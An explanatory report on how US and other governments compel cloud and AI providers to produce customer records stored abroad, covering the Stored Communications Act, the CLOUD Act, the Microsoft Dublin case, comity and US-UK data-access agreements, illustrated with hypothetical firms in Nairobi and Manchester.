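# How governments compel cloud and AI providers to hand over customer records held in other countries

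## Which records providers hold and which governments can claim them

Cloud and AI companies store records for customers all over the world, often in a country where neither the company nor the customer is based. A government that wants these records, most often for a criminal investigation, can ask the country where the data center is to collect them. It can also order a company that is subject to its courts to hand them over, wherever they are stored. Governments increasingly prefer such orders, so several countries can claim the same record, sometimes with conflicting demands.

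A provider is any company that stores or processes data for others, whether it runs a general cloud service, rents out AI chips or operates a chatbot. Its home state is the country whose law governs it or its parent company. The host state is the country where the data center is. In the early years of the cloud the two were usually the same, because American companies served the world from servers in the United States. That changed quickly. Amazon's cloud business, for example, opened its first US location in 2006, then added Ireland in 2007 and Singapore in 2010 (Schwartz 2018, *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*).

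### Content and non-content records

Content is what a customer stores, writes or receives. Non-content records, such as names, credit card numbers and the network addresses used to log in, describe the customer and how they use the service.

Records in a cloud account divide roughly into content, which the customer uploads or computes, and non-content records, which the company needs to run the account and send a bill. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, says in its *Data Privacy FAQs* that customer content covers the software, data, text and images that a customer transfers to it, along with any computational results. An AI model that a customer trains on rented chips is therefore content, and so is the training data. Names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing details are account information. Some records, such as resource labels and lists of who may use which machine,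 fit neither definition, and AWS advises customers to keep sensitive information out of them. A log of how many chips a customer ran, and for how long, is also a non-content record.

Chatbot records divide more simply into content and non-content. OpenAI treats the text and files that users put into its services or get out of them as content, and the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as non-content. Anthropic likewise separates prompts and responses from basic account information. Microsoft's *Law Enforcement Requests Report* also lists the history of IP addresses a user connected from as non-content data, though it can show roughly where a person was and when.

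US law protects the content of communications more strongly than other customer records. An investigator can obtain a customer's name, address and means of payment with an administrative subpoena, which requires neither a judge's approval nor notice to the customer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018). Obtaining content generally requires a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause to believe that the content contains evidence of a crime. The statute allows weaker orders for some older messages, but OpenAI's policy on government requests (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent for all content. The same statute generally forbids providers to give content directly to a foreign government, but it does not forbid them to share non-content records, such as the name of an account's owner.

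The two kinds of record can also sit in different countries. AWS customers choose the region where their content is stored, and the company promises not to move it except to provide the service or comply with the law. AWS makes no such promise about account information, which its *Privacy Notice* (2025) says may be stored in several countries, including the United States, or accessed from there. A similar split led to Microsoft's dispute with the US government. In 2013 investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for an email account they linked to drug trafficking. The company handed over the name, network address and telephone number, which it kept in the United States, but refused to produce the emails, which were in Dublin. The case reached the Supreme Court and prompted Congress to pass the CLOUD Act, the 2018 law on US access to data abroad.

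Other legal systems divide records into more categories. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, as published by the Council of the European Union, separates subscriber information from traffic data (the origin, destination, time and size of a communication) and defines content as data about the substance of what someone transferred. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the convention's implementation as unsettled more than a year after the signing ceremony. EU law has a further category for data that an authority requests only to identify a user, according to eucrim's *Spotlight E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*.

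Governments ask for non-content records, such as a user's identity, far more often than for content, such as conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for non-content records and 146 for content in the first half of 2026. The figures for the previous six months were 224 and 75. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025, 20 for non-content records and 2 for content.

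### Three links between a state and a record

A state can demand records because the data is on its territory, the company is subject to its courts, or the customer is its national or resident. For many records, all three grounds point to the same country, but they can also point to different ones.

Suppose a research firm in Nairobi rents AI chips in an Abu Dhabi data center from the local subsidiary of a US cloud company. The firm's staff also use a US company's chatbot for drafting and programming. The cloud subsidiary keeps a log in Abu Dhabi of how many chips the firm used each day and which account paid for them. Three governments can each point to a real connection with this log, because it is stored in the United Arab Emirates, the subsidiary's parent company is subject to American courts, and the customer is Kenyan.

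In a variant of the example, the firm rents its chips from a Chinese cloud company in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia replaces the Emirates and China replaces the United States, but the chatbot is still American.

| Record | Where the data is | Whose courts the company or its parent answers to | Where the customer belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and usage log with the US cloud company in Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | United States (parent), United Arab Emirates (subsidiary) | Kenya |
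| Files and usage log with the Chinese cloud company in Riyadh | Saudi Arabia | China, and Saudi Arabia for the local operation | Kenya |
| Conversations with the US chatbot | Wherever the company stores them | United States | Kenya |

The chatbot row depends on which company in a corporate group serves the user. OpenAI serves people who live in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which operates under Irish law, and most other users through a US company. If the Nairobi firm used OpenAI's chatbot, it would ordinarily be dealing with the US company, while a colleague in Dublin would be dealing with the Irish one.

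The links give governments different leverage. A host state can send police into the building. A state with jurisdiction over the company can punish it for disobedience, as a US district court did when it held Microsoft in contempt over the Dublin emails, though an appeals court later reversed that ruling. Kenya's connection to the customer gives it little hold over a foreign provider. It can order the Nairobi firm to produce the records, and providers encourage this. AWS, for example, tries to redirect governments that want content to the customer. But an investigator who suspects the firm may not want to warn it, and the firm may not have the provider's internal logs.

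Legal scholars disagree about how much the location of data should matter, and Schwartz sets out the two positions. Jennifer Daskal argues that global networks have made territory a meaningless basis for deciding who may have access to cloud data. Andrew Keane Woods replies that jurisdiction over such data has nearly everything to do with territory, if courts consider where the company is domiciled, where the crime occurred and the nationalities of the victim and the perpetrator, as well as where the data is stored. Daskal's argument fits the technology in some cases. In what Schwartz calls a data shard cloud, the provider splits files into pieces and keeps moving them between data centers in different countries, so the location of an email at any moment is close to an accident. Rented chips are different, because machines like those in Abu Dhabi stay in one place and the customer usually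 knows where they are.

### From mutual legal assistance to direct orders

Before governments began ordering companies to hand over data held abroad, they asked each other for it. Under mutual legal assistance, one government requests evidence and another collects it using its own legal powers. In 2018, the United States had such treaties with more than 60 countries, fewer than half the world's total. Countries without a treaty must send letters rogatory, which are requests from one country's courts to another's that the recipient has no obligation to answer.

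Suppose the Kenyan police suspect an employee of the research firm of defrauding a client in Mombasa, and want the employee's conversations with the chatbot. The crime, the suspect and the victim are all Kenyan, but an American company holds the evidence. If the police use the treaty route, their request goes first to the Office of International Affairs in the US Department of Justice, whose lawyers check it against the treaty and US law. Because the police want content, the request must show probable cause by the US standard. The office, or a federal prosecutor to whom it refers the case, then applies to a court for a warrant. The provider gives the data to US authorities, and the FBI removes anything the warrant does not cover before the rest goes to Nairobi.

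Mutual legal assistance requests take about ten months on average, according to a 2013 presidential review group, and the European Commission uses the same figure. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) explains why. Requests for computer records grew tenfold between 2000 and 2012. By 2013 each lawyer in the Criminal Division office that handles requests carried 264 cases on average, about twice what the office considered manageable, and the prosecutor general of Latvia held a press conference to complain about American delays. From the middle of fiscal year 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2020, the office hired 80 people and lost 79. In April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on the two teams that handle incoming requests still had more than 150 cases each.

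Staffing explains only part of the delay. Many foreign requests do not meet the probable cause standard when they arrive, so American lawyers write back for more facts. One official told the auditors that even sophisticated partners often needed at least one such round. Some parts of the process have improved. The FBI took 12 to 18 months to return results before it set up a dedicated unit in 2015, but averaged about four months per item between December 2016 and May 2020. The ten-month figure is therefore old and gives only a rough idea of the current delay.

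Demand for electronic evidence held abroad kept growing, and more than half of all criminal investigations now involve a cross-border request for it, according to a European Commission estimate reported by ComplexDiscovery. Foreign police could always ask a provider for records directly, but they depended on its willingness to cooperate. A legally binding order removes that dependence. The CLOUD Act confirmed that US warrants cover data stored abroad. In the European Union, a regulation that has applied since 18 August 2026 lets a judicial authority in one member state order records from a provider's establishment or representative in another. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* notes that the server's location makes no difference.

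Part of the ten-month wait is due to understaffed offices. The rest is due to a review in the provider's country, where officials and judges can refuse a request that would breach their own constitution. A direct order can avoid both the staffing delay and the review, which leaves the law of the country issuing the order as the customer's main protection.

### Orders, reports, seizures and covert collection

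Governments obtain customer records in four main ways. In one, compelled production, an authority orders a provider to find particular records in its own systems and hand them over. OpenAI requires such requests to identify the account and the period covered. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 146 of its 224 non-content requests and 62 of its 75 content requests.

Mandatory reporting doesn't require an order for a particular customer. A standing rule requires the provider to send certain records to a regulator or another designated body, either at intervals or when a specific event occurs. US banks have long had to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. US providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of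 2026 and received fewer than 800 government requests for user data in the same period. A reporting duty can thus transfer far more information than individual orders. Export controls on AI chips are now extending mandatory reporting to the identity of people who rent computing power.

In a seizure, police bypass the provider and take the servers from the building. Ordinarily, only the host state can do this lawfully, and the police may find only encrypted data on the servers. In covert collection, an intelligence agency taps a cable or breaks into a system without the provider's knowledge. A national security order from a US agency that forbids a company to tell the customer is secret but not covert in this sense, because the company knows about the order and its lawyers can read it. OpenAI is allowed to publish the number of such demands only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the second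 half of 2025.

Governments impose both orders and reporting duties on the provider, and a provider with a parent company in one country and a data center in another can receive incompatible instructions from two governments. The firm in Nairobi has files and a usage log stored in Abu Dhabi, and an American AI company holds its AI conversations. Which governments can make the providers hand over which of these records, and what can a provider do when one government demands a disclosure that another forbids?

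## How a US criminal investigation reaches data stored abroad

If the FBI suspected an employee of the Nairobi research firm of defrauding an American bank, it would use the Stored Communications Act to get the firm's files and usage log from Abu Dhabi, as well as the employee's chatbot conversations. This 1986 statute sets out what investigators must show before a provider has to hand over each kind of record. The FBI would not ordinarily need help from the Emirates or Kenya.

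The Act covers services that let people send or receive communications, and services that sell computer storage or processing to the public. Email, mobile phone, social media and cloud storage companies all qualify, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the CLOUD Act. An online shop does not qualify just because it has a website. A company that rents out AI chips to the public fits the second definition because it sells processing. A chatbot company probably qualifies too, although Congress wrote the definitions before the World Wide Web existed.

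### What investigators must show

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, usually cited as section 2703, sets the thresholds investigators must meet to obtain customer data. They have three main legal instruments, each giving them access to more data than the one before.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What the government must show | What the provider must hand over |
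|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An agency with statutory power, a grand jury or a trial court | Possible relevance to an investigation | Name, address, session times, network addresses, length and type of service, card or bank account number |
| Section 2703(d) order | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other non-content records, such as detailed usage logs |
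| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a crime | Content, and everything above |

The subpoena is by far the easiest to get. Prosecutors usually obtain one through a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 people that decides whether to charge someone with a crime. The documents only need to be ones that might reasonably be relevant, as Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire explain in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (2020). The recipient's main defense is that compliance would be unreasonable or oppressive. With a subpoena to the cloud company, the FBI could learn who opened the Nairobi firm's account, which card or bank account pays for it, which network addresses its staff connect from, and when they log in. In many investigations these records matter most, because they connect an account to a person.

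The log of how many chips the firm used each day is a harder case. The subpoena list includes session times and types of service but not a daily count of chips, so a careful prosecutor would ask a judge for a section 2703(d) order. The prosecutor must offer specific facts but need not show probable cause. The provider can object that the request is unusually voluminous or would otherwise impose an undue burden.

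The FBI needs a warrant to get the firm's files and the employee's conversations. An investigator must swear to facts that establish probable cause and describe the data with particularity, and the judge may not authorize a general search for evidence of any crime. The statute still lets the government use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order to get messages more than 180 days old, and some files in remote storage, if it notifies the customer. But in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and the Justice Department changed its practice to match.

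Investigators now also need a warrant for some non-content records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for the location records that phone companies collect from cell towers. Some commentators see the decision as an important change in subpoena law, and it could eventually protect other revealing logs.

Investigators can also stop a customer from deleting evidence while they prepare their application. A provider must preserve the records it has for 90 days if investigators request it, even without a court order, and a second request adds another 90 days.

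### The emails in Dublin

The Act did not address data stored abroad, an omission that became an issue in Microsoft's dispute over the Dublin emails. According to Judge Carney's opinion in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2016), Microsoft stored an account's contents near the location the user gave at sign-up, without verifying it. Once its system had moved an account to Dublin, the company deleted most of the account's data from its American servers, but its staff in the United States could still retrieve the emails with a database program. A suspect could therefore have messages stored in another country by selecting that country at sign-up.

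The magistrate judge who issued the warrant in December 2013 concluded that it applied to data stored in Ireland. Under the Act, the provider searches its own systems and sends the results, so nobody from the government would enter the Irish data center. The magistrate reasoned that such a warrant works like a subpoena, which covers records the recipient controls, wherever they are stored. The district court agreed.

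Microsoft replied that Congress had used the word "warrant", and that warrants don't apply outside the United States. It compared itself to a bank with a branch abroad. Microsoft argued that a US court can make the bank produce its own transaction records from that branch, but cannot make it open a customer's safe deposit box there and send the contents to the United States.

In July 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Microsoft. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the court found no such indication in this law, which Congress had passed to protect the privacy of domestic users. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but doubted that a provider's choice of server should put messages beyond the reach of US law. He also doubted that the government should be free to demand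 messages from any provider regardless of the customer's nationality, and he urged Congress to rewrite the statute.

Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the government's appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CLOUD Act became law on 23 March 2018, the government obtained a new warrant for the same emails, and on 17 April the Supreme Court declared the case moot and vacated the earlier rulings.

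The new provision, section 2713 of title 18, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose the content and other customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. It did not change the thresholds for subpoenas, orders and warrants. A provider can no longer object that the data is stored abroad, but it can still argue that it does not control the data.

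### Which company controls the data

Section 2713 does not define "control". The same term appears in the federal rules on what parties to a lawsuit must give each other, and judges have interpreted it there for decades. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to get it, whatever its rights. Hemmings and colleagues combine the two tests in a graph, with legal control on one axis and day-to-day control on the other. In their reading of the cases, a court can order production if the company has a great deal of either kind of control or a moderate amount of both.

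A parent company almost always controls the data of a subsidiary it wholly owns, because it can tell the subsidiary what to do. If the US cloud company owns all of its Abu Dhabi subsidiary, the FBI can serve the parent in the United States and expect to receive the Nairobi firm's records. Control is less certain when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary. Hemmings and colleagues suggest borrowing from banking law, which treats a stake of 25 percent or more as control and presumes that a stake below 5 percent is not control. They offer these numbers only as a starting point and concede that 25 percent might not be enough if a majority owner objected.

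It is harder for investigators to get a foreign parent's data by serving its US subsidiary than to get a foreign subsidiary's data by serving its US parent. A subsidiary cannot normally give its parent orders, so courts look for evidence that it gets the parent's documents anyway. In 2007 a federal court in Missouri ordered the US subsidiary of a German company to produce the parent's documents, because the two companies shared some managers and the subsidiary had obtained documents on request before. In a 2009 case between Zenith and Vizio, a New York court found that a subsidiary did not control its parent's documents, because it had no access to them in the ordinary course of business and the companies kept separate books.

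These rulings suggest how a court might treat the variant in which the Nairobi firm rents chips from a Chinese company in Riyadh. The company's US subsidiary probably controls the Riyadh log if its engineers administer customer accounts worldwide, but probably not if it only sells advertising.

A company can also have control without ownership. A US contractor that routinely handles a foreign client's data may have to produce it, even though the data belongs to the client. In a 2019 case in Alaska, a court held that a Xerox company had possession and custody of a database it ran for the state government, although the state had objected to disclosure. A contractor that could open a client's database but never has would have a stronger case for refusing. If a foreign-owned data center has American administrators, their routine access could bring its records within reach of a US order.

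The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that the analysis is the same whatever a company's corporate structure. Hemmings and colleagues answer that courts have repeatedly treated structure as one factor, and the subsidiary cases support them. The practical difference is small, since both sides accept that separate incorporation does not settle the question by itself and that control over a subsidiary's data depends on the facts. There is more serious uncertainty about how the precedents apply to cloud providers, because many come from lawsuits in which the company was a party and had a motive to hide documents. A cloud provider is usually a bystander to its customer's alleged crime, so a judge might ask for stronger proof of control before ordering it to produce anything.

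### When a US court can order a foreign company

A company's control over data matters only if the court has power over the company. The Constitution limits that power, known as personal jurisdiction, and section 2713 did not extend it. Jurisdiction is easy to establish over a company located in the United States. For a foreign company that serves American customers from abroad, judges examine the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the country. In civil cases about websites, they have considered how interactive the site is, whether the company promotes it to Americans and how many Americans use it.

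A 1983 case shows how a foreign parent company can be subject to a US court's power. A grand jury investigating tax evasion by Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company, subpoenaed the company through its wholly owned subsidiary in New York. The Second Circuit upheld the subpoena because any tax offense would have involved the subsidiary, parts of the alleged scheme had taken place in the United States, and two of the Swiss company's five directors lived there.

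If the Chinese cloud company in Riyadh also sells computing to customers in California, a US court may be able to order the parent directly to produce the log, without deciding what its American subsidiary controls. If the company has no American customers, staff or offices, the court probably cannot do this. Even a valid order is hard to enforce against a company with no assets in the United States that a court could seize or use to collect a fine.

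### Whether the CLOUD Act created a new power

European politicians saw section 2713 as a major expansion of American power. Sophie in 't Veld, then a member of the European Parliament, wrote that it gave the Americans "direct access to European databases", and the French government considered it a threat to its digital sovereignty. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the provision "simply codified" the law and practice from before the 2016 ruling. Peter Swire, who co-wrote the study of control, and Jennifer Daskal had both expected the department to win in the Supreme Court. On that view, Congress enacted the rule the Court would have adopted anyway.

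The oldest evidence for the department's position comes from banking. In the early 1980s, a grand jury investigating the drug trade subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for customer records at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade disclosure. A court held it in contempt, and an appeals court sided with the government, partly because formal requests to other countries would have delayed the grand jury. In the Marc Rich case, the Second Circuit stated the general principle that the duty to produce documents depends on control of them, not their location. The Justice Department has long recognized how much such subpoenas anger other governments, and it requires prosecutors to get written approval from its Office of International Affairs before sending one to a bank where foreign law blocks production.

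These precedents fit non-content records well. A cloud company's billing file is its own business record, much like a bank's list of transactions, and a subpoena could reach such records abroad long before 2018. Content is different because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that depositors have no protected privacy interest in a bank's records of their accounts, whereas the court in *Warshak* found that people have one in their email. The Second Circuit relied on this difference when it refused to apply the bank cases to the Dublin emails.

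In 2017 at least five federal trial courts elsewhere disagreed with the Second Circuit and ordered Google to produce content regardless of where its servers were. But the Second Circuit, which had ruled for Microsoft, was the only appeals court to have decided the question. The department also points to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties, which requires each country to be able to order companies on its territory to produce data that they control. The treaty shows that the principle was common internationally, but not what Congress meant in 1986.

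While it stood, the ruling for Microsoft led some providers to refuse orders for content stored abroad, even in investigations of US citizens for crimes in the United States. In February 2018, according to a CNN report that Hemmings and colleagues cite, the FBI could not obtain data from a Gmail account of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's lawyer, because Google had stored it on foreign servers. Investigators got a new warrant in April, when the CLOUD Act was in force.

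The department is therefore right about identity and billing records, and about its own practice before 2016, when providers routinely complied with warrants for content abroad. It overstates its case on content, because the Act settled a real legal dispute in the government's favor. In 't Veld's phrase "direct access" is wrong, because investigators still have to serve a provider with a subpoena, order or warrant for particular accounts. But the Act did weaken the position of Europeans who had hoped, before 2018, that storing their emails in Dublin would keep them beyond the reach of an American warrant.

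### Secrecy orders and requests to the customer

A customer may never learn that the government obtained their data. The government does not have to notify customers when it obtains non-content records or uses a warrant to get files in remote storage. The provider may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it. To issue a secrecy order, the judge must find reason to believe that telling the customer would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously damage the investigation. Under Justice Department policy, these orders should generally last no more than a year.

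Such orders are common. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* counts 1,823 in the second half of 2025, attached to 32 percent of the US demands the company received. A year earlier there were 3,864, attached to 35 percent. The number fell by about half mainly because Microsoft received far fewer US demands.

Justice Department policy gives organizations that use cloud services some further protection. In *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017), the department advised prosecutors to ask the customer for its data before going to the provider, if that is practical and will not compromise the investigation. The advice covers companies, universities, non-profit organizations and government agencies that pay a provider to store their records, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Tells Prosecutors to Gather Information from Subject Companies*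 (2017). A commentary on LexBlog noted that the advice does not limit prosecutors' legal authority to go straight to the provider.

The policy would probably help the firm in Nairobi little. A US court may have no power over a Kenyan company with no American business, so a prosecutor who asked the firm for its files would have to rely on its goodwill. Someone at the firm might warn the employee, which is a second reason to go to the provider and would support a secrecy order.

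### How often US investigators obtain content stored abroad

Since 2018, Microsoft has reported on demands for data stored outside the United States. In the second half of 2025, it received 5,587 demands for consumer data from US law enforcement. Of these, 115 (about 2 percent) were warrants for content stored abroad.

Demands for organizations' data are much rarer, and cross-border ones are rarer still. Over the same six months, police forces and prosecutors around the world sent Microsoft 190 requests about enterprise customers, compared with 27,412 about consumers. Microsoft disclosed content in 45 of the enterprise cases and only non-content records in another 49. In the other 96, it rejected the request, had no data, or persuaded the authority to go to the customer, or the authority withdrew the request.

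| Period | Enterprise requests worldwide | Content disclosures to US authorities | Non-US enterprise customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 166 | 16 | 1 |
| July to December 2024 | 173 | 20 | 5 |
| January to June 2025 | 168 | 23 | 5 |
| July to December 2025 | 190 | 31 | 3 |

The US disclosures nearly doubled over the two years, but the last column adds up to only 14 customers. According to Microsoft, two were in Europe, and one of those was a US government contractor. Azure, Microsoft's service for renting out computing power, hardly appears in the figures. The company disclosed an enterprise customer's Azure content once in the first half of 2024 and once in the first half of 2025. In the second case, a hacker had created the data and the customer agreed to the disclosure.

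The figures suggest that US investigators do not routinely search foreign companies' cloud files, at least at Microsoft and in criminal cases. Microsoft does not break down its non-content disclosures by the location of the customer or the data, so the figures do not show how often investigators obtain a foreign customer's identity, payment details or usage logs. Investigators need only a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order to get these records, which would identify who rents AI chips.

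Microsoft generally classes a customer as an enterprise if it buys more than 50 user licenses or an Azure subscription, so a small firm that uses only Microsoft's email may count as a consumer. A single request can cover several accounts. The 115 consumer warrants include any that Microsoft rejected, and some of the account holders may be Americans whose data is stored abroad. None of these totals include national security demands.

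## When a provider can refuse a US order, and what data-access agreements change

If a provider receives a US warrant for a foreign customer's files but another country's law forbids handing them over, it can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act created a formal procedure for this, but only for conflicts with the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have one. For every other country, the provider has to rely on comity, an older argument that the court should weigh the other country's law and interests before enforcing its own order.

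### The statutory motion to quash

The procedure is in section 2703(h) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Any company, US or foreign, that offers communication or computing services to the public can file the motion within 14 days of receiving the warrant, or later if the government agrees or the court allows it.

To file, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". US persons include citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, so the procedure would not protect the American subsidiary of a British firm.

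Winning is harder than filing. The judge can quash or modify the warrant only after finding that disclosure would in fact cause the provider to break the foreign law, that the customer really is foreign, and that the interests of justice favor the provider. On this last point the judge considers:

- the interests of the United States, including those of the investigators;
- the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure;
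- how likely and how severe the penalties are for the provider or its employees;
- the customer's location, nationality and ties to the United States;
- the provider's own ties to the United States;
- how important the information is to the investigation;
- whether investigators could get it in time by a less damaging route.

The statute does not rank these factors. While the judge considers the motion, the provider must preserve the files but usually does not have to produce them. If the customer is a national or resident of the foreign country, the provider may tell a designated office of that country's government that the warrant exists, even under a secrecy order. Without this notice, the foreign government might never learn that its interests were at stake.

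A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force and its own laws give providers similar opportunities to object. The motion also covers only content, so a provider cannot use it to protect a customer's name, payment details or usage log.

### Comity without an agreement

The CLOUD Act does not change common-law comity outside the statutory motion. A provider can therefore still argue comity when an order conflicts with the law of a country that has no agreement, or when an order for non-content records conflicts with the law of any country. But Congress preserved only whatever comity argument existed before 2018. Courts developed that argument largely in disputes over subpoenas and civil evidence, so a prosecutor could say that it carries little or no weight once a judge has found probable cause and issued a warrant.

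Courts usually take their list of factors from *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), a Supreme Court case about a plane crash in Iowa. The French manufacturers objected that French law barred them from handing over evidence. The Court said the French law did not take away an American judge's power to order production. It named five considerations: how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it is available another way, and which country's important interests would suffer more. Many lower courts also consider the hardship to the company and whether it acted in good faith.

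US courts have often enforced demands for records in criminal investigations despite foreign secrecy laws. In the 1980s, they required the Bank of Nova Scotia to produce its Caribbean records despite local bank secrecy laws. In 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korea's finances. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to use its mutual legal assistance agreement with China. The courts accepted the government's evidence that a request under that agreement would probably fail.

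Courts have occasionally sided with companies that resisted these orders. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Chicago set aside an order enforcing a tax summons for records at an American bank's branch in Athens, where employees risked prison under Greek secrecy law. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed a contempt order against a foreign bank that could not have complied without breaking a third country's law on that country's soil. The judges noted that the bank itself was not the focus of the investigation, which is usually true of cloud providers too. The ruling is probably the best precedent for a foreign provider with a data center in a third country.

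Comity arguments have also failed to protect non-content records. In *In re 2703(d)* (2011), which arose from the WikiLeaks investigation, a magistrate judge refused to vacate an order for Twitter account records. One account holder was a member of Iceland's parliament, but the judge did not think parliamentary immunity justified vacating the order.

In November 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, sent a cable telling American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act abroad, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*. One of its talking points, that companies can seek judicial review, is correct. But the cable was partly a response to rules in France and a debate in Malaysia, and neither country has a data-access agreement with the United States. A provider objecting on behalf of a French or Malaysian customer would therefore have only the common-law argument.

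### A firm in Manchester and a firm in Nairobi

Suppose the FBI suspects that an employee of a Manchester research firm defrauded an American bank, and serves a warrant on the US cloud company that stores the firm's files in London. If the warrant arrives on 1 March, the cloud company has until 15 March to file a challenge.

The company can easily show that the firm is British. It must then identify a British law that disclosure would break, and the best candidate is data protection law. A provider in Britain needs a legal basis both for processing personal data in response to an American request and for sending it abroad, as Deedman and Propp explain in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (2025). Britain had to show that its law would not block American orders made under the agreement. But the agreement does not let US authorities target people in Britain, so they would need an ordinary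 warrant for the Manchester files, which could still conflict with British data protection law.

The judge would weigh an American victim and an American provider against the British penalties, the firm's lack of US ties, and the chance of getting the files through the British authorities. The provider would probably lose if the files were central to the case and a treaty request would take months. Its chances would be better if the British police already had the files and could share them quickly.

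Now suppose the suspect works for the research firm in Nairobi, whose files are in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati law forbids the local subsidiary to release them. Neither Kenya nor the Emirates has a data-access agreement with the United States, so the provider has to argue common-law comity. It can point out that the files originated outside the United States and its staff in Abu Dhabi could face punishment. Prosecutors would reply that the files are important, the warrant is specific, and a request to the Emirates would be slow or futile. Judging by the bank cases, the provider would probably lose unless the threat to its staff was serious and the Emirates offered to collect the evidence promptly.

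| | Manchester firm's files | Nairobi firm's files | Either firm's usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about foreign law | Statutory motion | Common-law comity | Common-law comity |
| Deadline | 14 days | None in the CLOUD Act | None in the CLOUD Act, but a challenge to a section 2703(d) order must be prompt |
| Production while the judge decides | Usually on hold | On hold only if the court agrees | On hold only if the court agrees |
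| Exception that lets the provider tell the customer's government despite a secrecy order | Yes | No | No |

The last column shows that the Act gives little protection to people who rent AI chips. If investigators want only a customer's identity and computing usage, a British customer has no more statutory protection than a Kenyan one.

### How executive agreements work

The agreements mainly serve foreign police. Each one lifts, for a single country, the US ban on giving content directly to a foreign government. If the Manchester employee had defrauded a client in Leeds, British investigators could send an order for the employee's chatbot conversations straight to the American AI company, assuming it counts as a covered provider. No American judge or official would review the order first. Kenyan police investigating a similar fraud in Mombasa would still have to ask the US Department of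 Justice.

A data-access agreement removes the legal obstacle to handing over data, but any duty to produce the data comes from the law of the country that issued the order. A provider that objects goes first to the authority that sent the order and then, if that fails, to its own government, according to *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States can also declare that the agreement does not apply to a particular order.

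To approve an agreement, the attorney general, with the secretary of state's concurrence, must certify to Congress that the other country's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. The U.S. Code lists what they have to consider:

- adequate laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence, which membership of the Budapest Convention can demonstrate;
- respect for the rule of law and nondiscrimination;
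- respect for human rights, including free expression, peaceful assembly, fair trials, and freedom from arbitrary detention and torture;
- clear rules and effective oversight for the agencies that will request data;
- accountability and appropriate transparency about how they collect and use it;
- a commitment to the free flow of information across borders.

The country must also have procedures to limit what it collects and keeps about Americans. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement by joint resolution, which the president can veto. No court can review the attorney general's decision. The attorney general must review it every five years, and without a renewal the agreement no longer satisfies the statute.

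Each foreign order must concern serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and rest on credible facts. A judge or other independent authority must be able to review it before or during enforcement. The foreign government may not intentionally target Americans or anyone in the United States. It also may not target a foreigner elsewhere to get information about an American, or issue an order at the US government's request.

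Despite these limits, British police can still obtain some Americans' data, such as messages an American sends to a British suspect. Richard Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement and information security work for 13 years, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2025) that such data can then, in some situations, go to the US government.

### Why Britain sends so many more requests

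The British agreement took effect on 3 October 2022. By October 2024, British authorities had sent American providers 20,142 requests, according to a Justice Department report that Salgado analyzes in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (2025). Over about the same period, US authorities sent British providers 63. Deedman and Propp put the British total at 20,104.

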